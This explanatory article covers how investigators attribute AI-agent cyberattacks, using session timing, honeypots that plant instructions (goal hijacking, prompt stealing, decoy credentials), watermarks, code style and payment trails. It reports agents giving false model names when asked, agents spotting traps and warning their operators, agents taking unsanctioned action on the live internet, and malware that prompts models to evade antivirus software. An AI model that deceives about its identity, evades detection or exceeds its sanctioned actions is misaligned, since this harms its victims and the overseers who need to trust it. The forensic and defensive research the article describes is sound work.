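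GTG-1002 appears to have followed this pattern. According to usage logs described in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the group seemed to operate mostly from "9am to 6pm like a standard bureaucrat", did not work weekends and seemed inactive during a Chinese holiday. CyberScoop calls this evidence of a Chinese connection circumstantial, and it was a smaller part of the case than the other evidence cited by Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. Klein pointed to overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and to targets that closely matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

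Klein's account of the workflow suggests that the largely AI-run campaign followed office hours because people had to review Claude's work between steps. A person entered a target and clicked a button, Claude returned a list of what it had found, and it did not begin the next step until a person had reviewed the list. In Anthropic's examples, one to four hours of work by Claude accompanied two to ten minutes of human work, and two to six hours accompanied five to twenty minutes. Even a few minutes of review can confine many hours of AI work to office hours, because an agent that reaches an approval point in the evening has to wait until morning.

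The hours are good evidence that people took part in the campaign, but weaker evidence of who they were, since a group that wanted to implicate China could have worked Chinese office hours. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she thought the hackers wanted to be seen. If she is right, investigators should put less weight on any sign that was easy to fake.

### A day of timestamps

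Suppose a company finds an intruder's four sessions, A to D, in its network and collects a full day of logs containing about 18,000 commands. At least one session is active at every moment, and no hour has fewer than 300 commands, so a chart of commands per hour makes the intruder appear to work without sleeping.

The investigator then lists every wait of more than five minutes within a session and the action that followed. Session D was new that day. All the data here are invented, and the times are in UTC.

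| Session | Stopped | Resumed or started | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23:18 the night before | 01:07 | First use of a stolen password on a new machine |
| B | 00:26 | 01:11 | First login to the payroll database |
| C | 03:40 | 03:52 | First copying of design files out of the network |
| A | 06:15 | 06:21 | First login to the email server |
| D | New session | 06:24 | First scan of a subsidiary's network |
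| B | 09:33 | 09:41 | First copying of payroll records out of the network |
| C | 11:05 | Not by midnight | |
| B | 12:20 | Not by midnight | |
| A | 14:50 | Not by midnight | |

All six important steps fall between 01:07 and 09:41. After that, three sessions stopped and did not resume before midnight, while session D kept scanning. We would expect this pattern if the agent could scan without permission but needed a person's approval for anything more serious, and that person had gone home.

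The start of the day is the most informative part. Sessions A and B stopped 68 minutes apart but resumed within four minutes of each other. If each had waited for the same fixed period, they would have resumed 68 minutes apart. An outage at the model's host could have stopped both and let them resume together, but session C ran throughout, so a general outage is unlikely unless C used a different service. Better explanations are that a person sat down at about one o'clock and worked through a list of requests, or that a scheduler released waiting jobs at one o'clock. The investigator could check for a scheduler by looking for the same release time on other days.

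The waits of six, eight and twelve minutes are weaker evidence by themselves, since the slowest 1% of the housekeeping summaries in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* took about 13 minutes or more. The waits matter only because an important step followed each one.

One day of activity is not enough to rule out chance as the explanation for such a cluster. If *n* events fall at random around a 24-hour clock, the probability that some nine-hour window contains them all is *n* × (9/24)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, or about 4% for six events. But the two steps just after 01:00 probably belong to one sitting, as do the two at 06:21 and 06:24. Counting each pair as one event leaves four independent events and raises the probability to about 21%. If the same window contained all the activity on ten working days, with four sittings each day, chance would no longer be a serious explanation.

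Locating the person is harder. In China's time zone the decisions run from 09:07 to 17:41, an ordinary office day. In California in winter they run from 17:07 to 01:41, which would suit someone with a day job. Quiet weekends and holidays could help to decide between the two, but the logs cover only one day. Even if the investigator identifies the time zone correctly, the table shows only that somebody was probably approving steps, not whether that person chose the company as a target or was reviewing the work of an agent that chose it.

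### How timing can mislead

Fast, well-chosen reactions are stronger evidence of an agent than slow reactions are of a person. An agent can wait 30 seconds before each command to pass for a person, but a person cannot keep responding to unexpected errors as quickly as an agent can.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which of 14 models was operating a web browser, and found that timing was the most useful information. Adding random delays between actions sharply reduced accuracy. Accuracy largely recovered when the researchers retrained the classifiers on delayed sessions, because the classifiers then relied more on what the models did, such as where they clicked, and on the remaining variation in timing. An investigator will rarely have labelled examples with the same delays, so delays may work better in practice than they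 did in this experiment.

Delays between commands also leave some of the harness's own timing unchanged. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note in *Say Shibboleth* that harnesses differ in how long they let a slow command run before stopping it or leaving it in the background, and in whether they run several tool calls at once or one by one. Connections that all break off after the same number of seconds may therefore be a sign of a harness, although ordinary programs have fixed time limits too. Overlapping requests may come from one agent rather than several, because a single harness can send them together.

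An agent may be slow even when no one is trying to disguise it. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, the smaller of two DeepSeek models produced 51 tokens per second and the larger one 21, so switching to the larger model could more than double the time an agent takes to write its commands. Busy servers also add delay. In one test, a short request took 80% longer per token when it shared a machine with two very long ones. Simple time cut-offs are therefore risky. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), for instance, treats gaps that often exceeded 10 seconds as a strong hint of a human attacker, but acknowledges that the attacker could have been a slow agent.

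Rate limits and service failures can interrupt an agent during an attack. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran 400 automated attacks on a deliberately vulnerable server, 100 with each of four models. Anthropic's service was overloaded for part of that time, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs with Claude. Erdem at first counted these failures as the model refusing to continue, and corrected this only after checking the full logs. A victim would have had less information than Erdem, and might have concluded that a person had lost interest or noticed the defenders.

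Network lag can blur short gaps, especially when an intruder routes commands through several hijacked machines, but it has little effect on patterns that extend over hours. Queues can distort those longer patterns, because a job that someone approved in the afternoon may not run until night. Idle time is also common in legitimate use. In a day of records from a deployed coding agent, the median session was working for only 20% of its lifetime, and most idle periods lasted between one and ten minutes. Some of these sessions were waiting for a person, and others for another agent to finish.

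Finally, people can work around the clock in shifts. Three shifts could fill every hour of an activity chart without any AI, and staff in different time zones could approve an agent's steps at any hour. To recognise a human team, an investigator can check whether the gaps between actions within each shift are as long as a person's, and look for brief lulls or changes in habit at the handovers. An agent whose approvers work in shifts is harder to recognise, because its important steps would be spread over the whole day, much like those of an agent that needs no approval.

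## Planted instructions and decoys as tests for an AI agent

Defenders can learn more by testing an intruder than by relying on logs and timestamps, which record only what the intruder happened to do. They usually run the test inside a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders and records their activity. There they plant a written instruction to do something harmless that no intruder would otherwise do, such as running a command with a made-up name. A script will ignore the instruction, but a language model may follow it, because the model receives both its owner's instructions and the output of its commands as text and does not reliably distinguish between them. Attackers exploit the same weakness to hijack other people's AI tools, a technique known as prompt injection.

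A curious person might also follow the planted instruction, so the defender times the reply. If the reply follows the instruction and comes very fast, an AI agent is the most likely explanation, because a script is unlikely to follow the instruction and a person is unlikely to reply that fast.

### Palisade Research's honeypot

Two teams introduced honeypots of this kind in late 2024, according to Pasquini and colleagues. One was from Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems. Its honeypot, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, was a modified version of Cowrie, free software that imitates a server open to remote logins. The researchers gave it a login service with known flaws and changed the default users and replies to make the imitation more convincing. They ran it on ten internet addresses in various countries, under domain names that suggested sensitive sites,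 and made sure intruders could find it through Shodan and Censys, search engines for machines exposed to the internet.

The researchers first calibrated the test on their own hacking agents, built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Blunt orders to ignore all previous instructions worked less often than an "important message" asking the model to do one small thing before continuing its task. Such messages worked less often when they asked the agent to reveal its instructions. The live honeypot therefore used two planted instructions in sequence. The first was meant to make the intruder take an odd action (goal hijacking). Only an intruder that complied received the second, which was meant to extract its original instructions (prompt stealing).

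In one example, an intruder who asked for the machine's system version also received a note about a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. An ordinary script cannot work out that the key is "Washington". The correct answer triggered a request for a poem about the intruder's original purpose and goals on the server.

The test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read the text and type an answer. Most bots that attacked the live honeypot also replied in under 1.7 seconds, so the time limit can rule out people but not scripts.

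In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents, or roughly one per million. With so few hits, even rare false alarms could account for many of them. One intruder obeyed the first instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, right at the limit, but did not reveal its original instructions. Another obeyed, but too slowly to pass the timing test.

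The project's public dashboard, also called *LLM Agent Honeypot*, lists intruders that obeyed a planted instruction as potential agents, and those that also passed the timing test as confirmed agents. By December 2025 it showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 may include repeat visits, since they came from only seven addresses, and two nearly identical addresses account for six of the 14. There were already three confirmed agents when the security company Dropzone AI wrote about the honeypot, after 12.4 million attempts.

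These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. A low count could mean that few agents attacked or that many ignored the text. The time limit suited GPT-4o giving short answers, but Zhu and colleagues' timings showed that many current agents take longer over each step, so a defender who kept the old limit would mistake them for people.

### How newer models react

Pasquini and colleagues tried the "important message" approach on five current models (Claude Opus 5 and two versions each of the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek). In the message, they asked the agent to send the names of its model and harness to a particular address on the decoy server. In 30 attacks, the agents sent something to that address 27 times but never gave the model's true name. They sent empty messages, placeholders such as "test-model", or a false name suggested in the message.

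In all 21 runs counted, the agent also called the text a prompt injection during the attack, and in 12 it went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent had seen the lab's name, which contained the word "trap". The agents kept attacking but told their operator, who in a real attack could then avoid the machine or warn others. Agents can also act on such suspicions themselves. Those in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) decided whether to continue with a suspect machine or skip it.

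The 27 messages are useful to a defender who only wants to know whether a model is present, because an agent that replies with a false name has still read the request. An empty message is weaker evidence, since a scanner that tries every address on a server might send one. Defenders get better evidence by asking for something that only a reader who understood the text could supply, as Palisade did with the president's name.

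An untriggered trap is weak evidence that no AI agent encountered it. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Schneier (2026) published an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. The sender said it had surveyed sign-up forms for questions planted to catch AI applicants and had deliberately not applied through any of them. If the email is genuine, an agent found those traps without triggering any.

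Pasquini's team relied less on obedience by requiring an informative answer before the intruder could get something it wanted. Their decoy server released its login keys only to visitors that named their model and wrote several short work records. In tests with the same five models, the agents gave their model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, and none appeared to treat the request as hostile during the attack.

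The written records also allow a better timing test than a fixed time limit on replies. In one run, an agent using the model Kimi K3 waited only about eight seconds after its previous submission before submitting a 58-word note on how to undo a change. That is more than 400 words a minute, much faster than anyone types. A person could have pasted in prepared text, but it would have had to fit both the request and the fictional site the server had named.

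### Decoys that exploit how models read

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 defenses against attacking agents. Most of these defenses do not need a planted instruction. "Cloaks" hide what is valuable, for example with a false log entry saying that all known flaws have been fixed. "Traps" delay or stop the agent, for example with files that refer to one another in a circle. "Honey" reveals that a model is present, so it is the most useful of the three for attribution.

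One decoy is a link with the words "this is a trap" in its address. Skilled people would probably avoid it, but models often follow it. Another is a password containing special characters that look normal to a person but that a model reads differently, or the reverse. A person and a model copying the same password will then enter different strings. Some of these characters worked on all four models tested, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. A script that copied the file exactly might also keep the hidden characters, so this decoy is probably better at ruling out a person than a script.

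The techniques that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested together succeeded 55% to 67% of the time on average, depending on the model. However, false information counted as a success if the agent only recorded it in its notes, and a defender might have seen no sign of this. Wording a decoy as a direct order usually lowered the success rate, often because the model or its provider detected the manipulation.

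The team also ran trials on 11 capture-the-flag machines, which are practice targets for hackers. PentestGPT, an AI penetration testing tool running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without decoys and three times with ten decoys. It never found a way into a machine with decoys, which is why the paper's headline success rate for the defense is 100%. But it also failed to find a way into three of the machines when they had no decoys, so only the other eight are evidence that the decoys worked.

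Using many decoys may help less than the paper suggests. Against an agent hardened to spot them, each decoy worked 14.19% of the time, and the researchers calculated a 78.35% chance that at least one of ten would work. Their formula, 1 − (1 − 0.1419)<sup>10</sup>, treats every decoy as an independent trial. A model that recognises one decoy will probably recognise similar ones, so the true figure is likely to be lower. An intruder ignoring ten similar planted instructions is therefore weaker evidence that it is not an AI than ten independent tests would be.

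Decoys still work on newer models to some extent. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper based on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton at the security company Horizon3.ai, compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 red-teamers (people who attack systems to test them). It concludes that deception works on AI attackers as well as on people, but for different reasons.

The security company Tracebit has tried to stop agents as well as detect them. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes decoy secrets accompanied by text that triggers a model's safeguards, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. *Tracebit says context bombs can derail AI cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that one such text cut the share of attacks that gained full administrator rights from 57% to 5%, in a test with five models and 152 runs. An intruder that stops right after reading the text may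 well be a model with safeguards. But people and scripts also stop for many reasons, so a sudden stop is weaker evidence than a correct answer. The method also does not work on models without safeguards (Schneier, 2026, *Prompt Injections for Defense*).

Cox adds that in an earlier test with ten leading models, ordinary decoy credentials reliably detected AI attackers. But a decoy password raises an alarm no matter who uses it, so the alarm is good evidence of an intrusion but doesn't by itself show whether the intruder is an AI.

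### What recent honeypots have caught

Some of the largest recent totals count attacks on AI systems, not by them. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attempts against its decoys, which imitated AI infrastructure. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes intruders using much the same test that defenders use on them, planting instructions in AI services to find out whether a hidden agent would run a command.

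Reports of honeypots catching AI attackers are fewer. Amazon recorded the agent that carried out 94 actions, and Pasquini and colleagues have reported the first results from a small deployment. Their decoys recorded real attacks, including one by an agent that the researchers identified as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. They had not tested the model or the harness beforehand. They describe such findings as sparse so far.

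Planted text can also detect agents that are only reading the web. Monperrus (2026), in *Prompt Injection Experiment*, hid three instructions in tiny white text on a personal website for 11 days in April. To follow one, an agent had to visit a certain address and supply the instruction's code and its own name. The site logged 59 requests, including 11 from setup and testing. Only a request with both the code and a name counted as full confirmation. This rule is sensible because a program that follows every address it finds could supply the code without interpreting the instruction.

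The security researcher Candela hid instructions and fake credentials in the page code of a web honeypot. Within hours, the honeypot logged 58 requests in 19 minutes from what appeared to be a single agent. The visitor switched between several tools, picked out the fake credentials, sent requests in bursts and changed its approach partway through.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The requests came from an exit node of Tor, an anonymity network in which many users share addresses, so some of the apparent switching could have come from unrelated visitors. A person could manage the average rate of one request every 20 seconds, and a script can search a page's code for passwords. A correct answer to a planted instruction would have been stronger evidence, but Candela lists none.

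### False alarms

A person who pastes a honeypot's output into a chatbot and runs whatever command the chatbot suggests may follow the planted instruction. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues note that older AI penetration testing tools typically required users to work this way, running each command and pasting the result back. A slow but correct answer could therefore come from a slow agent, an agent that needs approval for each step, or a person using a chatbot.

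Researchers and authorised testers also set off these traps. Nearly a fifth of the requests that Monperrus logged came from the experiment's own setup and testing. An evaluation can also reach a honeypot without anyone intending it. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 evaluation attempts. If one of these agents had reached a honeypot, the honeypot would have correctly detected an AI agent, but its owner might have wrongly inferred that a criminal had sent it.

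A company that plants text on its own network may also catch its employees' coding agents, so it should put the text where no legitimate tool would need to read it.

### What a positive result leaves open

A correct answer to a planted question is good evidence that a language model is reading the honeypot's output. If the answer also comes too fast for a person to have relayed it, the model is probably connected directly to the tools that carry out the attack. Neither finding shows whether anyone is directing the agent.

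Zenity found attackers taking over exposed AI services and using them, without the owners' knowledge, to run autonomous agents against other organisations. A planted instruction at one of those organisations might reveal the agent, and the network address might lead to the hijacked service, but neither would identify the person who chose the target.

Palisade tried to fill this gap by using its second planted instruction to elicit the agent's original instructions, which would be direct evidence of where the intent came from. Even if an agent answered, its answer would need corroboration, because agents that send false model names when asked could just as easily invent a purpose.

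Honeypots can give some indirect evidence of how a target was chosen. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes decoys spread across cloud providers and regions, partly to distinguish internet-wide scanning from targeted attacks. If the same agent turns up at decoys across these providers and regions, it probably wasn't sent after one particular organisation, though someone may still have told it to scan the internet for victims.

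## Identifying the model behind code, text and tool traces

Some agents will name their model when a honeypot prompts them to, but others make up a name, so investigators look for evidence that does not depend on the agent's answer. Knowing the model is useful mainly because it shows which company may hold records of the intruder's instructions. Direct traces, such as a model's name written into malware, are the strongest evidence. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider adds to a model's output, come next. The style of the code or prose is weaker evidence, but it is often all an investigator has.

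### Direct traces

A program that uses a hosted model has to specify the model and show that it is authorized to use it. Its code therefore usually contains the model's name, the service's web address, a prompt and an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone with a copy of the program can look for these, although some malware authors encrypt or scramble them.

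Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes two pieces of malware that called a model while running. Google identified one of them, PROMPTFLUX, in early June 2025. It prompted Gemini, Google's own model, for new code that antivirus software would not recognise. It contained an API key and requested a model labelled "gemini-1.5-flash-latest". That label points to the newest stable version, so it identifies the model family, but only Google's records could show which version answered on a given day. PROMPTFLUX also saved the model's answers to a log file on the infected machine. Google concluded that the malware was still in development, partly because its author had disabled some unfinished features, including the one that updated its code.

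In 2025, APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while sending prompts through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one prompt, it requested a single line of Windows commands to collect details of the computer and its network, and in another, a line to copy the user's documents into one folder. It ran the returned commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the malware probably used stolen access tokens, in which case the account behind them belonged to another victim.

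A prompt inside malware does not always identify a model, or even show that the malware uses one. FRUITSHELL, which Google also describes, contains prompts meant to get it past AI security tools. QUIETVAULT contains a prompt for AI tools already installed on the infected machine, as the malware in the Nx attack did. The model therefore depends on what the victim had installed, and any records are probably under the victim's account.

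An agent leaves similar traces wherever its harness runs. Harnesses commonly keep settings, instructions and transcripts of past sessions in folders with recognisable names. Their web requests carry headers, short lines of text that often include the name and version of the program making the request. If the harness runs on the victim's machine, a responder can look there for these files and for connections to a model's service. If it runs on the attacker's server and sends only commands to the victim's machine, the files will be on that server. Headers are easy to fake, and a genuine one may identify only the harness, which might work with several companies' models.

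### Watermarks

A language model writes by choosing each token from several plausible ones. In a common type of watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary at each step into favoured and unfavoured tokens, and the provider's software makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. Readers rarely notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens.

Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary at each step. Ordinary text of *T* tokens should then contain about *T*/2 favoured ones. If it contains *g*, the detector calculates *z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4), which measures how far the count is above the number expected by chance. For 130 favoured tokens out of 200, *z* is about 4.2, and ordinary text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times. A ten-token command is much less informative. All ten tokens would be favoured by chance in about one of every 1,024 commands, and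 an intrusion may involve thousands. Commands also leave a model little choice of wording, so there is less room for a watermark.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee et al., 2026) points out that a watermark exists only if the provider chose to add one. *Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang et al., 2026) describes code watermarks that insert redundant structures or special characters, and notes that their forensic use is limited because they require control over how the model generates its output. An intruder who runs a model on private hardware can leave the watermark out.

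Editing can also remove a watermark. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) put watermarked text through an automatic paraphrasing tool. A standard watermark, which makes the model favour certain tokens, survived less well than a new kind, which alters the model's internal activity as it writes. But paraphrasing human text also made the new watermark's detector slightly less accurate. For code, *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that rewriting a program without changing what it does weakens watermark detection, and that deliberate obfuscation can reduce some detectors' accuracy to chance.

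### Style in code and prose

Anyone can analyse style, because it doesn't require a secret key or a provider's help. The usual method is to have each candidate model perform the same tasks, train a classifier on the results, and then run the classifier on the unknown sample.

*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether classifiers can tell which model wrote a C program. The best classifier picked the right model from five candidates 95.4% of the time. Comments in the code were an important clue. Removing them lowered another classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%.

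Code from different models also differs in more than comments and names. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) uses 50,000 programs from 20 models. It reports 88.5% accuracy in identifying which of the 20 wrote a program, although its detailed results show about 86% to 87%. With five closely related OpenAI models, accuracy was 95.8%, and it fell only to about 90% after a standard tool had shortened the names of variables and functions. The paper attributes this to differences in how the models structure programs and pass data around inside them. However, the researchers appear to have trained a separate classifier on the altered code, so a classifier trained only on unaltered code might do worse.

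These were favourable conditions, because the classifiers had been trained on other programs by the same versions of the same models. Ko and colleagues tested attribution on versions that were not in the training data. Their method adapts a language model separately to each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) and checks which adapted model best predicts the unknown text, token by token. It limits how much any one token can count, so that a few unusual words don't determine the result. For familiar versions, accuracy was 99.7% on familiar kinds of text and 98.0% on unfamiliar kinds. It fell to 84.3% on new versions of the same families, and to 74.3% when both the version and the kind of text were new. Developers release new versions often, so an investigator's classifier will frequently be out of date.

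Results were much worse in a broader test, *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), which used code in nine programming languages from people and from 77 models in 11 families. It scored classifiers by macro-F1, which gives every family equal weight and penalises both missed samples and false matches. The best classifier scored about 33 out of 100, against about 6 for random guessing. It recognised human code almost perfectly but mistook nearly half the code from the StarCoder family for human work. The average score across all classifiers, some of them very weak, fell from about 15 on models seen in training to about 5 on new ones.

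These scores are probably much lower than the 95% in the smaller studies because there were more candidate models and the code was more varied. Malware from a real intrusion is more like the varied collection. All these studies also used whole programs or passages of text, which contain much more evidence than a few short commands. A large number of commands may still help identify a model, since Lugoloobi and colleagues could recognise 14 models by how they operated a browser.

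Asking a chatbot whether it wrote code is unreliable. Barkhordar and Thapa put this question to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising their own code and rejecting other code, was between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. When shown two programs, most of the models tended to pick the longer one as their own. After the researchers removed comments and standardised the formatting and variable names, ten of twelve results were at chance, although a trained classifier could still separate most pairs.

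Newer models are far better at identifying which model wrote a piece of prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs and asked them to identify the source without a list of candidates. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab 60% of the time and the exact model 11% of the time. It named the right lab almost every time for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 35% of the time for texts from the other eight labs. An investigator could use this method on the notes and reports that agents leave behind, though these differ from the texts in the test.

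### When the right model is not on the list

Most of these classifiers choose from a closed list, so they always name one of the candidates, even if none of them wrote the sample. Suppose a classifier covers five models and identifies them correctly 95% of the time, but 40% of the malware it examines comes from other models. It will misattribute all of that 40%, so it will be right about only 57% of the samples overall (0.60 × 0.95). Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their classifier.

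The alternative is to allow the answer "none of these", usually when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more unknown models but also more genuine matches. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested this on 17 image generators known to the classifier and 10 unknown ones, with the threshold set so that 95% of images from the known generators passed. The hardest unknown generators to reject were those made by fine-tuning (further training) a known one. Text classifiers are likely to have the same problem, because a fine-tuned model may keep much of the original's style.

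Models can also resemble each other because one was trained on the other's output, which is called distillation. In a separate experiment, Ko and colleagues gave their method only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates and tested it on seven recent models from the DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi families. The method answered "none" if no adapted version predicted a text better than the original, unadapted model. It did so for at most 0.4% of each model's texts. It matched 94% of one MiniMax model's texts to Claude and 91% of one DeepSeek model's texts to GPT. In contrast, it answered "none" for 68% of Falcon3's texts and 75% of Granite's, so it could reject all three candidates when the style was different enough.

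Leaving the list open does not solve this problem. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the three strongest models attributed at least 89% of the texts from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. The researchers consider this consistent with Anthropic's reports that the companies that made the two models distilled Claude. An investigator who relied on such a result might ask Anthropic for records of an intrusion in which nobody had used Claude. If Anthropic found nothing, the investigator might wrongly conclude that its records were incomplete.

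In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) test whether a text came from a particular known model or from an unknown source. They prove that the chances of a false match and of a missed match both shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. This guarantee holds only if the unknown source is distinguishable from the known model, which is less certain when one has learned from the other.

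Someone may also deliberately imitate another model's style. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026), automatic rewriting made classifiers attribute text to a different, chosen model in 47% to 70% of cases. "The style resembles Claude's" is therefore a safer finding than "Claude wrote this", unless a direct trace supports the stronger claim.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. According to ESET (2025), the program used a freely available language model to write scripts during an attack, and decided whether to steal or encrypt files based on prompts prepared in advance. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* identified the model as an open-weight one from OpenAI, meaning that others could download its weights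 (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it themselves.

The technical description was sound, but the program was a research prototype, not the work of criminals. Md Raz, a doctoral student, and colleagues at New York University had written it and called it Ransomware 3.0. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that they wanted to show how a language model could carry out a complete attack. ESET had found the code on VirusTotal, a site where people upload files to check them for malware. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the confusion arose because the researchers had uploaded their prototype there.

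ESET had called PromptLock a proof of concept from the start, which was a reasonable reading of the code. Tom's Hardware went further, with the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models". In an update dated 3 September, ESET acknowledged the close resemblance to the academic prototype but maintained that its findings "remain valid" and that PromptLock was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description is defensible for the program, but would mislead readers who took "case" to mean an attack.

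Correctly identifying the program and its model had not shown who wrote it or why. A file's presence on VirusTotal shows that somebody uploaded it, not that anybody used it against a victim. To attribute such a program to criminals, an investigator would need other evidence, such as an infected organisation, a ransom demand or a server that had received stolen files.

### What the model's name reveals

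In each of these cases, analysts identified the model mainly from the malware's code, but the model's task and the people behind the malware were quite different from case to case.

| Malware | Model | What the model did | Who made or used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash, latest version | Supplied code to evade antivirus software | Unknown, though file names suggest a financial motive |
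| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Turned fixed requests into Windows commands | APT28, for spying on Ukraine |
| PromptLock | An open-weight OpenAI model | Wrote scripts to search, copy and encrypt files | University researchers, for a demonstration |

Identifying the model does not establish execution autonomy, which depends largely on the software around the model. PROMPTSTEAL's developers decided what to collect and wrote each request in advance, so the model chose little more than the wording of the commands. PromptLock left more of the attack to its model. Identifying the model does not establish the origin of intent either, since spies, thieves and researchers can all use the same one.

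Identifying the model lets an investigator know whom to ask for records, which can be very informative. In one case Google describes, TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's command server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

The company that trained an open-weight model, such as the one PromptLock used, may have no records of its use, but if a commercial service ran the model, that service may have them. PROMPTSTEAL used an Alibaba model through Hugging Face, so Hugging Face, or a company running the model on its behalf, was more likely than Alibaba to have records. Investigators should therefore find out who ran the model as well as who trained it.

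If the attackers ran the model themselves, the best remaining evidence is the computer they used. Malware that calls such a model has to contain or look up that computer's address. The model is hard to overlook on a disk, since 32 billion weights stored at two bytes each take up about 64 gigabytes. If the checksums of the model's files match those of the published version, the investigator has identified the model exactly. Fine-tuned weights will not match, but the configuration files may contain the original model's name. The software that ran the model may also have kept logs of the prompts, which would be much better evidence of what someone asked it to do than the model's name.

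## Following accounts, servers and payments to a person

Even if a model's name leads investigators to a company with records, they still have to connect those records to a person. They usually do this by tracing what the operation had to obtain. An AI agent needs access to a model, a computer to run its harness and network addresses to connect from. Many operations also need a domain name, such as for a fake login page. Somebody has to pay for these or steal them, and if the aim is profit, somebody has to collect the money.

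| What the operation needs | Records | What they can reveal about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Sign-up details, login addresses, API keys, prompts | A name or phone number, and what the person asked for |
| Computing | Hosting account, remote logins, files on the server | Who rented the server and who used it |
| Network addresses | Connection logs, internet providers' customer records | A home or office connection, perhaps used once by mistake |
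| Domains | Registration and payment records | An email address that the person also uses elsewhere |
| Money out | Card payments, cryptocurrency transfers | The cardholder, or the exchange that sold the coins |
| Money in | Ransom demands, wallets, sales of stolen data | Who collected the proceeds or bought the data |

A single record is easy to falsify, so investigators look for the same detail in two places that the intruder would have wanted to keep separate. For example, they learn little from a server rented under a false name until its user logs in from a home IP address that was also used to access a personal email account.

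Ransoms paid in Bitcoin are often traceable because every transfer appears in a public ledger. Investigators follow the coins from one address to the next until they reach an exchange that has checked its customer's identity. An AI agent could write the demand and move the coins, so these steps alone do not prove that a person took part. A withdrawal to somebody's bank account is much better evidence of a person's involvement.

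### A stolen copy of Claude

The best evidence is often in the session logs that coding agents keep on the computers where they run. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, draws on a large collection of such logs from attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, so the collection probably overrepresents careless attackers.

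One of the fullest sets of logs comes from a server that an attacker had broken into and was using to attack others. The owner noticed, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to OpenAnalysis (OALABS), a research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions, with prompts, tool use and the models' written reasoning. The recovered files document breaches of at least 14 companies.

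The prompts show how the attacker and the AI divided the work. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave vague orders such as "recon this". Claude then researched exposed services, wrote attack code and collected data. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* adds that the person supplied the targets, goals and credentials. The AI therefore had a high degree of autonomy in carrying out attacks that a person intended.

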